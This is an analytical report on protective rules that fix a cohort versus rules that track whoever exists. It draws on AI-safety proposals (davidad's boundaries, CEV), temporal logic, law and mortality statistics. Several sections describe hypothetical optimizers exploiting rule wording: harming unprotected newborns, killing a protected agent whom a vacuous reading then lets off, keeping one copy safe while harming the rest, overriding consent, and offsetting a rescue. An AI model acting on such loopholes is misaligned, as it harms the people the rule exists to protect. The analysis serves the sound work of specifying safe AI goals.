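# Rules that protect only those alive when they are made: attrition and unprotected successors

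## Rules that list the protected and rules that describe them

A protective rule forbids some kinds of harm to some set of agents. An agent, for this purpose, is anything that takes in information, makes decisions and acts in ways that keep it going. People and animals are agents and, on a generous view, so are firms, nations and software systems. The rule's drafter must specify which agents it covers, either by listing individuals or by giving a description that newcomers may later fit. The choice makes no difference on the day the rule takes effect, but it matters later because the individuals on a list die and their replacements are not on it.

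Drafters can leave the choice open without noticing. In January 2023 the AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, later a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, gave "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite goal for an advanced AI system in a comment under the post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reprints the remark. "Existing" can mean the beings who exist when somebody issues the rule or those who exist when the AI system acts.

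### A village of ten

An invented village has ten inhabitants, all adults. On 1 January the council adopts a rule that nobody may injure an existing villager. In March one of the ten dies, and in June a couple has a child, which brings the population back to ten. If "existing" means existing on 1 January, the rule now protects the nine surviving adults but not the child. If it means existing at the time of the act, the rule protects all ten inhabitants.

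Both readings forbid injuring any of the nine surviving adults, so they agree about most conduct. But suppose somebody wants to build a kiln whose fumes adults can tolerate and infants cannot. The first reading permits the kiln and the second forbids it. They disagree because of the birth. If the old villager had died and no child had been born, both readings would protect the same nine people. Because the village has ten people before and after, the headcount would not show any change in whom the rule protects.

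The fields that deal with these two kinds of rule share no settled names for them, so this report uses plain labels. A *snapshot rule* protects a fixed set of agents, those that exist on its date of issue. The agents it protects are its *protected cohort*. A *tracking rule* protects whichever agents fit its description at the time of each action. A *successor* is an agent, such as the village child, that comes into existence after a snapshot rule's date of issue and that the rule does not cover. *Attrition* is the shrinking of the protected cohort through death, merger, division or replacement.

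*Coverage* is the share of agents alive at a given time who belong to the cohort. In the village it is 100 per cent in January, still 100 per cent after the death, and 90 per cent after the birth. Let S(t) be the set of agents alive at time t, and suppose the rule is made at time 0. Among the living, a tracking rule protects S(t), while a snapshot rule protects only S(0) ∩ S(t), the original members who are still alive. Coverage at time t is therefore |S(0) ∩ S(t)| / |S(t)|.

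A human neighbour who spotted the gap in the village rule would probably treat the child as protected anyway. An *optimizer* is an agent that searches for the best way to reach its goal within the rules that bind it. It has no reason to treat the child as protected unless its goal gives it one. If the kiln is the best way to reach its goal that the rule permits, a thorough search will find it.

### Which reading davidad had in mind

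The comment leaves unclear which reading davidad meant. He offered the phrase as a more specific version of "end the acute risk period", which means getting through the period when advanced AI might destroy humanity. If that period is short, the two readings cover nearly the same group, because few successors have had time to arrive.

His later remarks lean towards tracking. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue, he agreed that he meant the boundaries around moral patients (beings whose welfare counts for its own sake), humans above all and, to some degree, animals, plants and perhaps institutions. He also suggested that an AI system might use boundaries to identify the humans in its model of the world. A system that identified humans this way would presumably find a newborn as well as an adult, but this is an inference from the method, since nobody in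 the exchange asked him about dates. The phrase also may not be his settled position. He called it his "current favourite" in 2023, and by January 2026, according to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he had grown more hopeful about collaborating with AI systems, some of which he considered aligned enough already.

A rule in plain English can leave it unclear whether it protects a fixed list of beings or whoever fits a description, but a formal specification has to settle this. davidad's Open Agency Architecture, a plan for building safe AI that he published in December 2022, relies on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that people can write down a set of understandable features of a finite stretch of modelled future, such that keeping all of them near zero is feasible and makes it very likely that humanity survives.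 According to the compilation, his optimism rested largely on progress in formalizing boundaries. Anyone who turns boundary violations into such a feature has to add them up over either the beings present at the start of the stretch or those present at each step. The two totals will hardly differ for a plan that runs for a week, but by the end of a plan that runs for two centuries, the first will not count violations against anyone then alive, unless lifespans change a good deal.

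### What a boundary is

In davidad's phrase, "boundaries" is a technical term that he shares with Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions in physical or abstract space. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. In each case, the outside affects the inside mainly through a limited set of channels. Respecting a boundary, in Critch's usage, means making one's approach depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Consent matters to davidad too. He points out in the 2024 dialogue that a boundary-protector that ignored consent might stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour that the patient wants removed.

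Critch had given a fuller account in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the world into an inside (the "viscera"), a boundary, and an environment. The environment acts on the inside through the passive part of the boundary (roughly, perception), and the inside acts on the environment through the active part. Suppose an observer knows the present state of the inside and the boundary. If also learning the state of the environment would not improve the observer's forecast of what the inside and the active boundary do next, nothing is leaking in. Critch calls the inward leak infiltration, measures it as a quantity of information, and defines a matching quantity for outward leaks. Both are zero for a perfect boundary. Real skins and walls are not perfect, hence "approximate".

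On this account, a living system is an inside and a boundary that together make decisions that keep the system in existence. Critch prefers "living system" to "agent" because many living things are not very agent-like, even when they can be said to have preferences. Below, "agent" includes those living things too.

This definition includes no date of issue. A child has the same kind of boundary as its grandmother, and a bacterium has one as soon as its parent cell finishes dividing. The restriction to existing beings therefore comes entirely from the wording of the rule. A drafter who wants to exclude successors needs a reason that the concept of a boundary does not provide.

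### Attrition, repeal, breach and amendment

Attrition is particularly easy to overlook when a rule is about boundaries, because members of the cohort can die without anyone crossing one. The compilation excerpts an explanation of davidad's plan in which Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin use cancer as an example. Cancer develops inside the patient's boundary, so a system that only preserves boundaries could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably would not prevent deaths from cancer.

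davidad took the same line in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024). A reader had asked whether it counts as piercing a boundary to let somebody die while holding back a cure. "Definitely not", he replied, since failing to do good is not an impact on the person. Destroying all of somebody's food sources without touching the body was "almost surely not" a violation either. He concluded that boundary prohibitions would need a handful of positive goals beside them, such as the provision of clean water and food. Another reader wondered whether the answer about the cure could hold when the disease is itself about to break the boundary. On davidad's view, at any rate, an agent could comply perfectly with the rule for as long as it likes and the cohort would go on shrinking.

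People can also lose protection through repeal, breach or amendment, which superficially resemble attrition. In a repeal, the village council votes to abolish the rule, and everyone it protected loses protection on the same day. A breach has an offender and usually a victim, and the rule against it remains in force. The council might also amend what the rule forbids, for instance by permitting fumes below a certain strength. Everyone on the list would then stay on it but have less protection.

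Attrition happens without anyone repealing or breaking the rule. The text stays the same, the surviving members keep all the protection they started with, and the only record of the change is in the register of deaths. A single event can fall under two of these headings, since murdering a member of the cohort breaches the rule and also shortens the list. But the list would run out even without murder, and then nobody would have a repeal to contest or a culprit to accuse.

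### "Currently existing humans"

The same ambiguity appears in a much better-known proposal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an extremely capable AI system should act on what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder, rather than on what they ask for. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to a whole population. The AI does whatever most people would agree in wanting if they knew everything it knows, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. Where they would still disagree, over pizza toppings for example, the AI leaves things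 alone.

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose idealized wishes go into the calculation. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a prediction for "humanity as a whole", a phrase that could include people not yet born. In Arbital's standard wording, the base is "currently existing humans". "Currently" most naturally refers to the day the finished system does its extrapolating, rather than the day the page was written, because the page presents the proposal as something people can agree on now for an AI that others will build later. On that reading, the base is fixed on that day and excludes everyone born afterwards.

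The village child left out of a protective rule loses a safeguard against injury, whereas a person left out of an extrapolation base loses a say in the outcome. She may still do well if the people in the base would want her to. Arbital uses this point to answer people who would add other mammals to the base, arguing that if humans ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will include caring about them. People still disagree about whose wishes belong in the base.

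### The case for a snapshot

One reason to choose a snapshot, despite what happens to the village child, is that it is definite and people can agree on it. Arbital defends "the people who are still alive" as a simple circle to draw that includes everyone in the current political process. The living can also object to being left out. The page treats the choice as a Schelling point, an option people converge on because it stands out to all of them. A commenter there replied that several other circles look about as natural, including one that gives weight to future generations.

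A list is also easier to check. An inspector applying a snapshot rule compares an individual with a register, while one applying a tracking rule needs a test that gives the right answer for beings nobody has yet seen. No such test is ready for sentient beings or bearers of boundaries. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI system might detect the boundaries it has to respect through causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring from data what causes what. The post's author asked a researcher in that area whether causal discovery could find agents in the real world, and remembered the answer as roughly "yeah possibly".

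A tracking rule also has to settle more borderline cases than a snapshot rule. One reader of the dialogue with davidad asked when a fetus or a baby gets a boundary of its own. The drafter of a snapshot rule must answer this only for pregnancies under way on the date of issue, while under a tracking rule the question comes up with every pregnancy. Even under a snapshot rule, somebody must still recognize the listed individuals decades later, which may be hard if they have merged or split.

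A snapshot also prevents anyone from enlarging the list by creating new members. Arbital does not give this reason, but it follows from the definition of a snapshot. Suppose ten people vote on how to use a common resource, under a rule that gives a vote to every agent of a certain type that exists at the time of the vote. If one of them can copy software that meets the description, eleven copies are enough to outvote the original ten. A list of voters fixed at an earlier date prevents this, unless someone learned the date early enough to make the copies beforehand.

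The strength of this argument depends on the agents and on what membership brings. It matters most where agents are easy to make and each has a vote or a claim on resources. It matters little for a ban on injuring human beings, because children take years to raise and the neighbours only have to avoid injuring one more child. So the best argument for a snapshot is weakest in the village example, where leaving the child out looks worst. Tracking rules have other weaknesses, but a parent's ability to add a protected child is a minor one.

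The immunity also has a drawback. Because nobody can add to the list, it can only get shorter, and if its members are mortal, it will eventually be empty while the rule still exists. What does the rule still require as the agents it covers die, merge or divide? What will an optimizer do if it can foresee that the constraint will loosen over time and that newcomers were never protected? Once the whole cohort is gone, whom does the rule still bind, and for whose benefit?

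## What the rule requires after a protected agent dies, merges or splits

A drafter can promise in English that the villagers will "always" be safe without deciding what the promise requires once one of them is gone, but has to decide when writing it in temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with "always", "next" and "eventually". Computer scientists use such logics to prove that a program or machine will keep some property however long it runs. Some of their systems have parts that disappear, merge or copy themselves, so they have had to work out what a promise about a part requires afterwards.

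### The two rules as formulas

Let Safe(x) mean that agent x is unharmed. Let ∀x mean "for every agent x alive at the time in question", and let □ mean "now and at every later time". The two kinds of rule use the same symbols in a different order:

- Snapshot rule: ∀x □ Safe(x)
- Tracking rule: □ ∀x Safe(x)

If ∀x is outside □, an inspector lists the living agents once, on the date of issue, and tracks each of them from then on. The inspector instead makes a new list at each later date if ∀x is inside □.

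In a population that never changes, the order of "every" and "always" makes no difference. Goranko and Rumberg (2020), in *Supplement to Temporal Logic*, derive one direction of this equivalence for a "constant domain", where the same objects exist at all times. They show that if each object will always have a given property, then at every later time all objects will have it. Whatever is true today will always have been true, so for any later date there is an earlier day on which every object was going to have the property from then on. The same objects exist at the later date, so they all have the property then. If even one new object is born in between, this last step fails because the earlier statement did not cover that object.

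Engineers who need a guarantee to cover newcomers put the quantifier inside the claim about the future, so that it ranges over whoever exists then. Platzer (2012), in *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, proved that cars under a simple control scheme never collide, even though new cars keep joining the road. His logic has a fixed set of all possible cars and gives each car i a marker, E(i), which is 1 while the car exists and 0 otherwise. "Every existing car" means "every possible car whose marker is 1". If the cars on the road start with compatible positions, speeds and accelerations, then after any run of the system, no two cars that exist at that point are in the same place.

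Platzer's guarantee covers cars that were not there at the start, but his model lets a car join from a slip road only if it is compatible with every car already there. A car therefore cannot suddenly appear in front of a fast one. The village has no similar restriction on births. If the kiln is already burning when the child is born, the council can comply with a tracking rule only by putting the kiln out.

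### When an individual has no successor, or two

The marker E(i) can represent birth and death, but merger and division are harder because each possible car remains itself throughout. Gadducci, Laretto and Trotta (2023), in *Specification and verification of a linear-time temporal logic for graph transformation*, object that a fixed universal stock of items rules out cloning. They also describe a puzzle that arises without cloning. If an item is present in one state of a system, absent in the next and present again in the one after, it is unclear whether the system destroyed the item and created it anew or reused an old name. Similarly, a village register that lists an Anna in January, none in February and an Anna in March doesn't show whether the two entries refer to the same person.

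Gadducci and Trotta (2021) explain in *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* that in older models, the set of things one can talk about usually never shrinks from one moment to the next. They consider this a strong assumption without enough justification, and they avoid it with a solution from the philosopher David Lewis. Each moment has its own set of individuals, and a *counterpart relation* connects the individuals of one moment with those of the next. A name has a meaning only within its own moment.

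A counterpart relation C is a set of pairs (x, x′), with x taken from the earlier moment and x′ from the later one. Each x′ paired with x is a counterpart of x. An agent that survives unchanged has one counterpart. An agent that dies has none, two agents that merge share one, and an agent that divides has several. A newborn is an x′ that is nobody's counterpart. Gadducci and Trotta's 2023 paper deals with nodes and links in a changing network, and this report applies the idea to agents and protective rules.

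If everyone had exactly one counterpart, "x will be safe at the next step" could mean only one thing. Otherwise it can mean two, and Gadducci and colleagues have an operator for each:

- O Safe(x) holds if x has at least one counterpart at the next step that is unharmed.
- A Safe(x) holds if every counterpart that x has at the next step is unharmed.

The readings differ most when a protected agent has died. A dead agent has no counterparts, and therefore no unharmed counterpart, so the O clause fails. The A clause holds, but only because there are no counterparts left for it to apply to, just as a council without elephants can truthfully report that all its elephants are vaccinated. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*.

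In this invented example, all three changes happen in a single step. On Monday the living agents are *a*, *b* and *c*, who belong to the protected cohort, and *d*, a successor. By Tuesday *a* has died, *b* and *d* have merged into *m*, and *c* has split into *c1* and *c2*. Both *m* and *c1* have suffered harm, but *c2* has not.

| Protected agent | What happens | Counterparts on Tuesday | O reading | A reading |
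|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | dies | none | fails | holds vacuously |
| *b* | merges with *d* | *m* (harmed) | fails | fails |
| *c* | splits in two | *c1* (harmed), *c2* (unharmed) | holds | fails |

The two readings agree only on *b*, because it has exactly one counterpart. The O reading is stricter about *a* and more lenient about *c*, so neither reading is more protective in every case. If a drafter required both, each agent would need at least one counterpart, and all its counterparts would have to be unharmed. All three rows would then fail, including *a*'s, even if she died in her sleep.

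### "Always safe" and "never harmed"

A protective rule has to cover more than one step, and the same difference between readings arises when it does. Gadducci and colleagues use an O reading at every later step: they define □ Safe(x) to hold if x has some unharmed counterpart at each one. Under their definition, the snapshot formula ∀x □ Safe(x) is false from the start if any member of the cohort will ever die.

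In standard temporal logic, a drafter could replace "x is always safe" with the equivalent formula ¬◇¬Safe(x), where ¬ means "not" and ◇ means "eventually". It reads "it is not the case that x will eventually suffer harm". The paper warns that this equivalence fails in the counterpart version, where ¬◇¬Safe(x) only requires that no counterpart of x ever suffer harm, so an agent with no counterparts satisfies it. A council that resolves "each villager shall always be safe" therefore promises more about death than one that resolves "no villager shall ever be harmed", though few councillors would notice the difference.

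Division also causes problems for "always safe". Suppose that on Tuesday the optimizer harms *c1* and spares *c2*, and that on Wednesday it spares *c1*, which has recovered, and harms *c2*. On each day *c* has an unharmed counterpart, so □ Safe(*c*) holds even though both counterparts have been harmed. A drafter could catch this by checking one step at a time, requiring that *c* is safe now and that some counterpart of *c* is safe at the next step and will always be safe from then on. This version is false in the example because it follows a single line of descent. In standard temporal logic, step-by-step versions like this one are equivalent to the originals. Gadducci and colleagues prove that these equivalences fail in their logic, but hold again if each agent has at most one counterpart.

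### What each reading would have an optimizer do

The A reading has a serious gap if the drafter defines Safe carelessly. The rule would forbid the optimizer from breaking *a*'s arm but allow it to kill her. Suppose *a* did not die in her sleep and the optimizer killed her. She would still have no counterpart on Tuesday, so A Safe(*a*) would still hold, because the formula tests only the condition of whoever is left after the step.

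The repair is to make Safe a condition on acts. Let Safe(x) on Monday mean that nothing the optimizer does on Monday injures or kills x, whether at once or later. Killing *a* on Monday then breaches the rule that day, while she is still alive and the rule still applies to her. So does giving her a poison on Monday that kills her on Friday. With this repair, the A reading is close to davidad's position on withheld cures and fits how most people understand a ban on injury.

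The O reading needs no such repair, since a dead agent fails the clause whatever the cause of death. But a natural death then breaks the rule too. If the cohort is mortal, no plan satisfies the rule permanently, and the optimizer's behaviour depends on how its designers told it to handle a constraint it cannot meet. If it has to keep violations few or late, it will have an incentive to keep the named agents in existence regardless of the consequences. It might keep a dying patient on a respirator she has refused, or confine a mountaineer to his house. For Critch and davidad, respecting a boundary depends on the consent of whoever is behind it, and the O reading gives an optimizer a reason to override that consent when it matters most to the person.

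The same wording that is too strict for a grandmother is too loose for agents that can divide, such as software. One unharmed counterpart is enough for O, so an optimizer could store a copy of a protected program and do anything to the running ones.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar motive in research on the side effects of AI systems. They studied agents that are penalized for changing their surroundings, and compared several baselines for measuring the change. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every departure from it, including those that other people cause. In one of their small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. The agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the human eating the sushi would count as a change. Krakovna and colleagues called this interference.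 A snapshot rule on the O reading gives an agent the same kind of reason to interfere with the villagers.

Krakovna and colleagues also considered an inaction baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Under a protective rule with this baseline, a death would count as a violation only if the person would have lived without the optimizer, so the unwanted respirator would serve no purpose. But the inaction baseline can lead to what they called offsetting. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt may afterwards put it back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, an optimizer that had pulled a drowning villager out of the river would have a reason to throw her back in. They dealt with this by restarting the comparison at every step, so that a completed rescue becomes part of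 the new baseline. Their experiments used toy grids and graded penalties rather than binding rules, but the repair for the A reading is similar in that each act is judged when the optimizer performs it, against the people alive at the time.

### Clauses that name two people

A clause can also lapse for a survivor because of the way it mentions the dead. Gadducci and colleagues illustrate the cause with a world whose only node has no counterpart at the next step. The formula O(true), which requires only that there be a next step, is true in that world. Adding "there is some x such that" to the front makes the formula false, even though the rest of it doesn't use x. This happens because moving to the next step requires a counterpart for every individual the formula has introduced so far.

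Suppose the council writes one clause for a couple, *a* and *b*, requiring on the A reading that both be safe at the next step. In the worked example *a* dies, so the pair has no counterpart and the clause holds vacuously, even though *b* lives on in *m* and *m* has been harmed. If the council had written a separate clause for each of them, the one for *b* would have failed, as it does in the table, and the harm would have counted as a breach.

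The O reading does not protect the survivor either. The joint clause fails as soon as *a* dies, and nothing the optimizer does to *b* afterwards can make it fail further. If the optimizer only counts broken clauses, this clause then gives it no reason to leave *b* alone.

The paper mentions an alternative definition that requires counterparts only for individuals that occur in the part of the formula being evaluated. It does not adopt this definition, in order to keep the presentation simple and to suit its implementation in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The alternative would fix the case of the idle x but not that of *b*, because both members of the couple occur in the clause. Other logics for changing populations avoid the idle case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic System FOTL(VD) for the Minimal FOTL with Varying Domain Semantics* includes an axiom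 that allows a quantifier to be dropped if its variable appears nowhere else. The safe course for a drafter is to write a separate clause for each person.

### Keeping or dropping the departed

Some duties a council might take on, such as protecting graves or carrying out wills, make sense only if the rule can still refer to people after they have gone. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, compare two logics that differ on this point. They apply them to databases that change as a business process runs and takes in new data from outside.

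In *history-preserving* logic, a formula can refer to an object that is in the database now even after the object has disappeared. In *persistence-preserving* logic, the formula can refer to the object only while it remains continuously in the database. Once the object leaves, a statement about it is trivially true or trivially false, depending on how the formula uses negation.

Two formulas about students illustrate the persistence-preserving logic. The first requires that every student have some possible future in which she remains in the database until she graduates. The second requires only a possible future in which she either graduates or drops out of the database. The formulas differ in a single connective, since the first uses "is present *and*" and the second uses "*if* present, *then*". This is the same difference as between O and A, but it was reached independently and for practical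 reasons, because a university that reports its graduation rate has to decide whether to count dropouts.

The choice between the logics also affects what a computer can check. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues call a system *run-bounded* if there is a ceiling on the number of distinct objects that ever appear in any one run, and *state-bounded* if there is a ceiling on the number present at any one time. A village that lasts for ever but never has more than a hundred inhabitants is state-bounded but not run-bounded, since new people keep arriving as others die. For state-bounded systems in which the same outside query can return a different answer each time, they prove that an algorithm can settle every question in the persistence-preserving logic, but that no algorithm can do so for the history-preserving one. They also prove that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system is state-bounded,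 so somebody has to establish the ceiling by other means.

The proof of the positive result depends on reusing names. A persistence-preserving formula cannot refer back to a departed object. The checker can therefore give that object's name to a new object without changing the truth of any such formula, so a limited set of names is always enough.

A snapshot rule can be checked even after everyone on its fixed list has died. A permanent register of ten names adds only ten entries to each state, which hardly raises the ceiling. The difficulty arises with rules that create a lasting duty towards everyone who ever lives, such as a ban on disturbing any grave, because the list of the dead grows without limit. Reused names are still a hazard for the council. If the clerk gives a dead villager's number to a newborn, the register will protect the wrong person, and no choice of formula can prevent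 the council from losing track of which individuals were named.

### Who decides what counts as a counterpart

Gadducci and colleagues treat the counterpart relation as part of the description of the system. Their logic gives the consequences of calling *m* a counterpart of *b*, but not a reason for doing so. In the worked example, Tuesday's coverage depends heavily on which agents count as counterparts, even though the events are the same in every case. On Monday the cohort makes up three of the four living agents, so coverage is 75 per cent. On Tuesday the living agents are *m*, *c1* and *c2*. If agents continue through both merger and division, all three are counterparts of cohort members and coverage rises to 100 per cent. If agents continue only through division, coverage is two in three, and if they continue only through merger, it is one in three. If they continue through neither,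 it is zero.

These figures also qualify the earlier argument for snapshots, that nobody can enlarge the list by creating new members. Creating new members adds no names to the list, but if every product of a division counts, one protected program can split into a hundred protected programs. If each has a vote, the fixed list no longer prevents ballot-stuffing.

Company law has had to settle the question for mergers, chiefly on behalf of creditors. Under section 259 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs a large share of big American companies, a corporation that merges into another ceases to exist separately. Its rights and its debts pass to the surviving corporation, and creditors can enforce the debts as if the survivor had incurred them itself. If debts died with the debtor, a company in difficulties could merge its way out of them. The solution has a side effect. Creditors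 of the absorbed company now have a claim on assets they never bargained for, and the survivor's own creditors have to share. (Labour law has separate tests for when a new employer takes over an old one's duties to its workers.)

Courts have been less willing to let a merger transfer the benefit of a protection than the duty to pay a debt. A patent licence is a useful comparison because it is, in effect, the patent owner's promise not to sue the holder. In *PPG Industries v. Guardian Industries* (1979), an American federal appeals court considered licences that PPG had granted to Permaglass, a company that then merged into Guardian. The court held that the licences did not pass to Guardian, which could not acquire Permaglass's immunity by absorbing the company. A merger can therefore end protection in law as well as in logic, and here the court's reason was to avoid giving that protection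 to an outsider.

States, which make promises to each other through treaties, also unite and break up. The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties* (1978) sets out what happens to their treaties when they do. The treaty database LegaCarta, in its entry on the convention, describes state succession as one state replacing another in responsibility for a territory's international relations. Because the territory stays in place, it shows which new state corresponds to which old one. The convention took eighteen years to come into force and few states have joined it, so it is better evidence of how lawyers think about the problem than of what states do.

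When states unite, the convention's general rule is that a treaty in force for one of them continues in force for the new state. The treaty applies only to the territory where it applied before, unless the new state extends it by notice or the parties agree otherwise. By this rule, the half of *m* that used to be *b* keeps its protection and the half that used to be *d* gains none, which the table does not allow for.

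Under the convention, when part of a state separates, a treaty that covered the whole territory continues for each of the resulting states, whether or not the old one survives. There are exceptions, such as when continuing the treaty would defeat its purpose. Newly independent states, meaning former colonies, fall under a separate part of the convention and do not have to keep the treaties their rulers made for them. Their territory is also unchanged, but the drafters, whose preamble refers to decolonization, judged it fairer to treat each one as a newcomer than as a counterpart of the old state.

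The clause for a couple also has a parallel here, in a joint promise that survived the loss of a party. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of locks on the Danube. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992. Hungary argued before the International Court of Justice, among other things, that the treaty had lapsed because one of its two parties had disappeared. In 1997 the court rejected the argument and held that the treaty bound Slovakia, but only because it had created rights and obligations attached to that stretch of the river. The court declined to decide whether the convention's rule on separation binds states in general.

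The treaty lawyers' halfway answer, which protects only the part that was protected before the merger, works when the parts remain distinguishable, as two territories do along an old border. If engineers merge programs *b* and *d* into *m* by averaging their internal settings, no part of *m* can be identified as the former *b*, so the drafter has to protect all of *m* or none of it. For a ban on injury, protecting all of it looks like the safer mistake. If *m* is unprotected, an optimizer that finds *b* in its way can remove it by arranging a merger, and a killing could be passed off as a merger. Protecting *m* also gives *d* a protection that nobody promised it, but this usually burdens the neighbours little unless *d* merged with *b* to escape the lawful use of force.

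Votes, money and property need a different rule, because giving every counterpart a full claim takes something from everyone else. The *Vienna Convention on the Succession of States in respect of State Property* (1983), which also covers archives and debts, has separate articles for states that unite, lose a part or dissolve. Two successor states cannot each own all of the old state's gold, though both can honour the same ban on attacking a neighbour. A drafter who lets protected agents divide can likewise give each part full protection from injury but only a share of the original vote.

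## How fast a closed group of protected agents shrinks

Once a drafter has settled which later agents count as counterparts, the speed of attrition can largely be calculated. The protected cohort of a snapshot rule is a closed group, which members can leave but nobody can join. Pension funds and life insurers routinely forecast the size of such groups, and Thomas Jefferson did a similar calculation in 1789 to decide how long a law should bind. The forecast depends on the members' ages and the risk of death at each age.

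### Survival curves and hazard rates

A *survival curve*, ℓ(x), gives the share of newborns who are still alive at age x. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The *hazard rate*, μ(x), is the rate at which those who have reached age x are dying, as a fraction of their number per year. At a hazard of 0.02, about 2 in every 100 people of that age die in a year. Each can be worked out from the other:

- μ(x) = −ℓ′(x) / ℓ(x), where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the survival curve
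- ℓ(x) = exp(−∫₀ˣ μ(u) du)

A villager aged *a* on the date of issue has already survived to that age, so her chance of living another *t* years is ℓ(a + t) / ℓ(a). If the cohort starts with n(a) members of each age, the expected number left after *t* years is the sum over all ages:

N(t) = Σₐ n(a) · ℓ(a + t) / ℓ(a)

This assumes that the risk at each age stays the same over the years. If medicine improves, each generation needs its own curve, but the sum is calculated the same way.

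If the hazard is a constant, λ, age makes no difference, and the whole group shrinks by the factor e^(−λt) over time t. Its *half-life*, the time in which half the remaining members die, is fixed at 0.693/λ. If the half-life is ten years, a quarter of the group is left after twenty years and an eighth after thirty.

The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed in 1825 that an adult's risk of dying rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years, so a closed group of people shrinks at a faster rate as it ages. If the risk is 1 per cent a year at 65, which is realistic for a fairly rich country, a group of 65-year-olds loses half its members in about 22 years, half of the remainder in the next seven, and half of those left in just over four more.

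A thousand agents with a constant half-life of ten years take about a century to dwindle to one. A thousand 65-year-olds take more than 20 years to lose half their number, but under Gompertz's law only one is left after about 47 years. When a rule protects people, most of the group can therefore survive for decades and the rest die quite suddenly.

### Companies

Companies have a nearly constant hazard of death. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed 26,561 firms that had traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a firm as born in the year it first reported sales in a commercial database, and as dead in the year it stopped. A firm's risk of death in a given year depended very little on its age, although fewer firms died in their first few years on the market than a constant hazard would imply.

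The estimated half-life depended on the treatment of firms that were still alive when the data ended. Counting only firms that had appeared and disappeared within the period gave about seven years, which is too short because it leaves out the long-lived ones. Three methods that included the survivors gave between 10.5 and 12 years. *Corporate Darwinism*, a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School of a separate study, reports a stable half-life of about ten years for British companies too. Of 1,513 companies in 1948, 19 were left seventy years later, a few more than the 12 that a constant ten-year half-life predicts.

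The model is least reliable for the firms that last longest. Using a hazard of about 0.1 a year, Daepp and colleagues calculated that roughly 1 company in 22,000 would survive a century. But their estimate from the data that included surviving firms was 0.058, which gives about 3 in 1,000, nearly seventy times as many. The gap between the two predictions is much smaller over a decade. They also acknowledge that some companies, especially in Japan and Europe, have lasted for hundreds of years. A drafter could use these figures to predict when half of a group of protected firms will have gone, but not when the last one will go.

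Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of the deaths in the North American data, against 8 per cent for bankruptcy and liquidation together. Daepp and colleagues point out that a company that disappears in a merger often persists in some form inside another organization. Whether it has left a protected cohort depends on the counterpart relation. If the merged firm counts as the continuation of both its parents, as it does for debts under Delaware law, mergers cause no attrition. By this report's own calculation, removing mergers from the hazard would lengthen a ten-year half-life to about 18 years, assuming that merged firms face the same risks as others. A further 15.2 per cent of the deaths were firms that had become unlisted, some of which presumably stayed in business.

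A legal definition can change the half-life of a group of companies more than most economic events. For human beings, what counts as death is rarely in doubt, though who belongs to the group can be.

### Holocaust survivors

Survivors of Nazi persecution are a closed group, because nobody born today can become one. The Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany negotiates compensation for Jewish survivors and keeps records of them. Its *Holocaust Survivors Worldwide* (2025) put the number of Jewish survivors at 220,800 in October 2024, with a median age of 87.

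The Claims Conference's *Vanishing Witnesses* (2025) projects that nearly half of living Holocaust survivors will die by 2031, 70 per cent by 2035 and about 90 per cent by 2040, when 21,300 will remain. The projections use mortality rates among people who receive payments or social services that the organization funds. Ghermezian writes in *70 Percent of Holocaust Survivors Worldwide Will Be Gone Within a Decade* (2025) that the analysis separates those rates by sex, birth year, region, type of compensation and level of home care.

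The mixed-age formula gives similar results. The Claims Conference publishes the share of survivors in each age band. Applying the Gompertz hazard from the example above to the middle of each band leaves 57 per cent alive after six years, 34 per cent after ten and 14 per cent after fifteen. The organization's own projections are slightly over 50, 30 and 10 per cent. The formula slightly overestimates survival at all three points, perhaps because many survivors live in countries where old people die sooner than in the example.

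The projected rate of loss also rises, as Gompertz's law implies. Ghermezian reports that the number of survivors in Israel is projected to fall from 110,100 in late 2024 to 62,900 in 2030 and 29,700 in 2035, a loss of about 10 per cent a year until 2030 and 14 per cent a year after that. Worldwide, the projections imply a loss of nearly 20 per cent a year between 2035 and 2040.

Past counts show this acceleration less clearly. Around 2020 JPR, the Institute for Jewish Policy Research, estimated that about one survivor in ten was dying each year and that the proportion was rising. In January 2026 the Claims Conference (2026) counted 196,600 survivors, 11 per cent fewer than in the 2025 overview, which suggests an annual rate not far from JPR's. But the two organizations counted differently, and a few years is a short time to show a trend. The median age in the 2026 count was still 87, because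 deaths were concentrated among the oldest even as every survivor aged. For the same reason, the death rate of a mixed-age group rises more slowly than each member's risk of dying.

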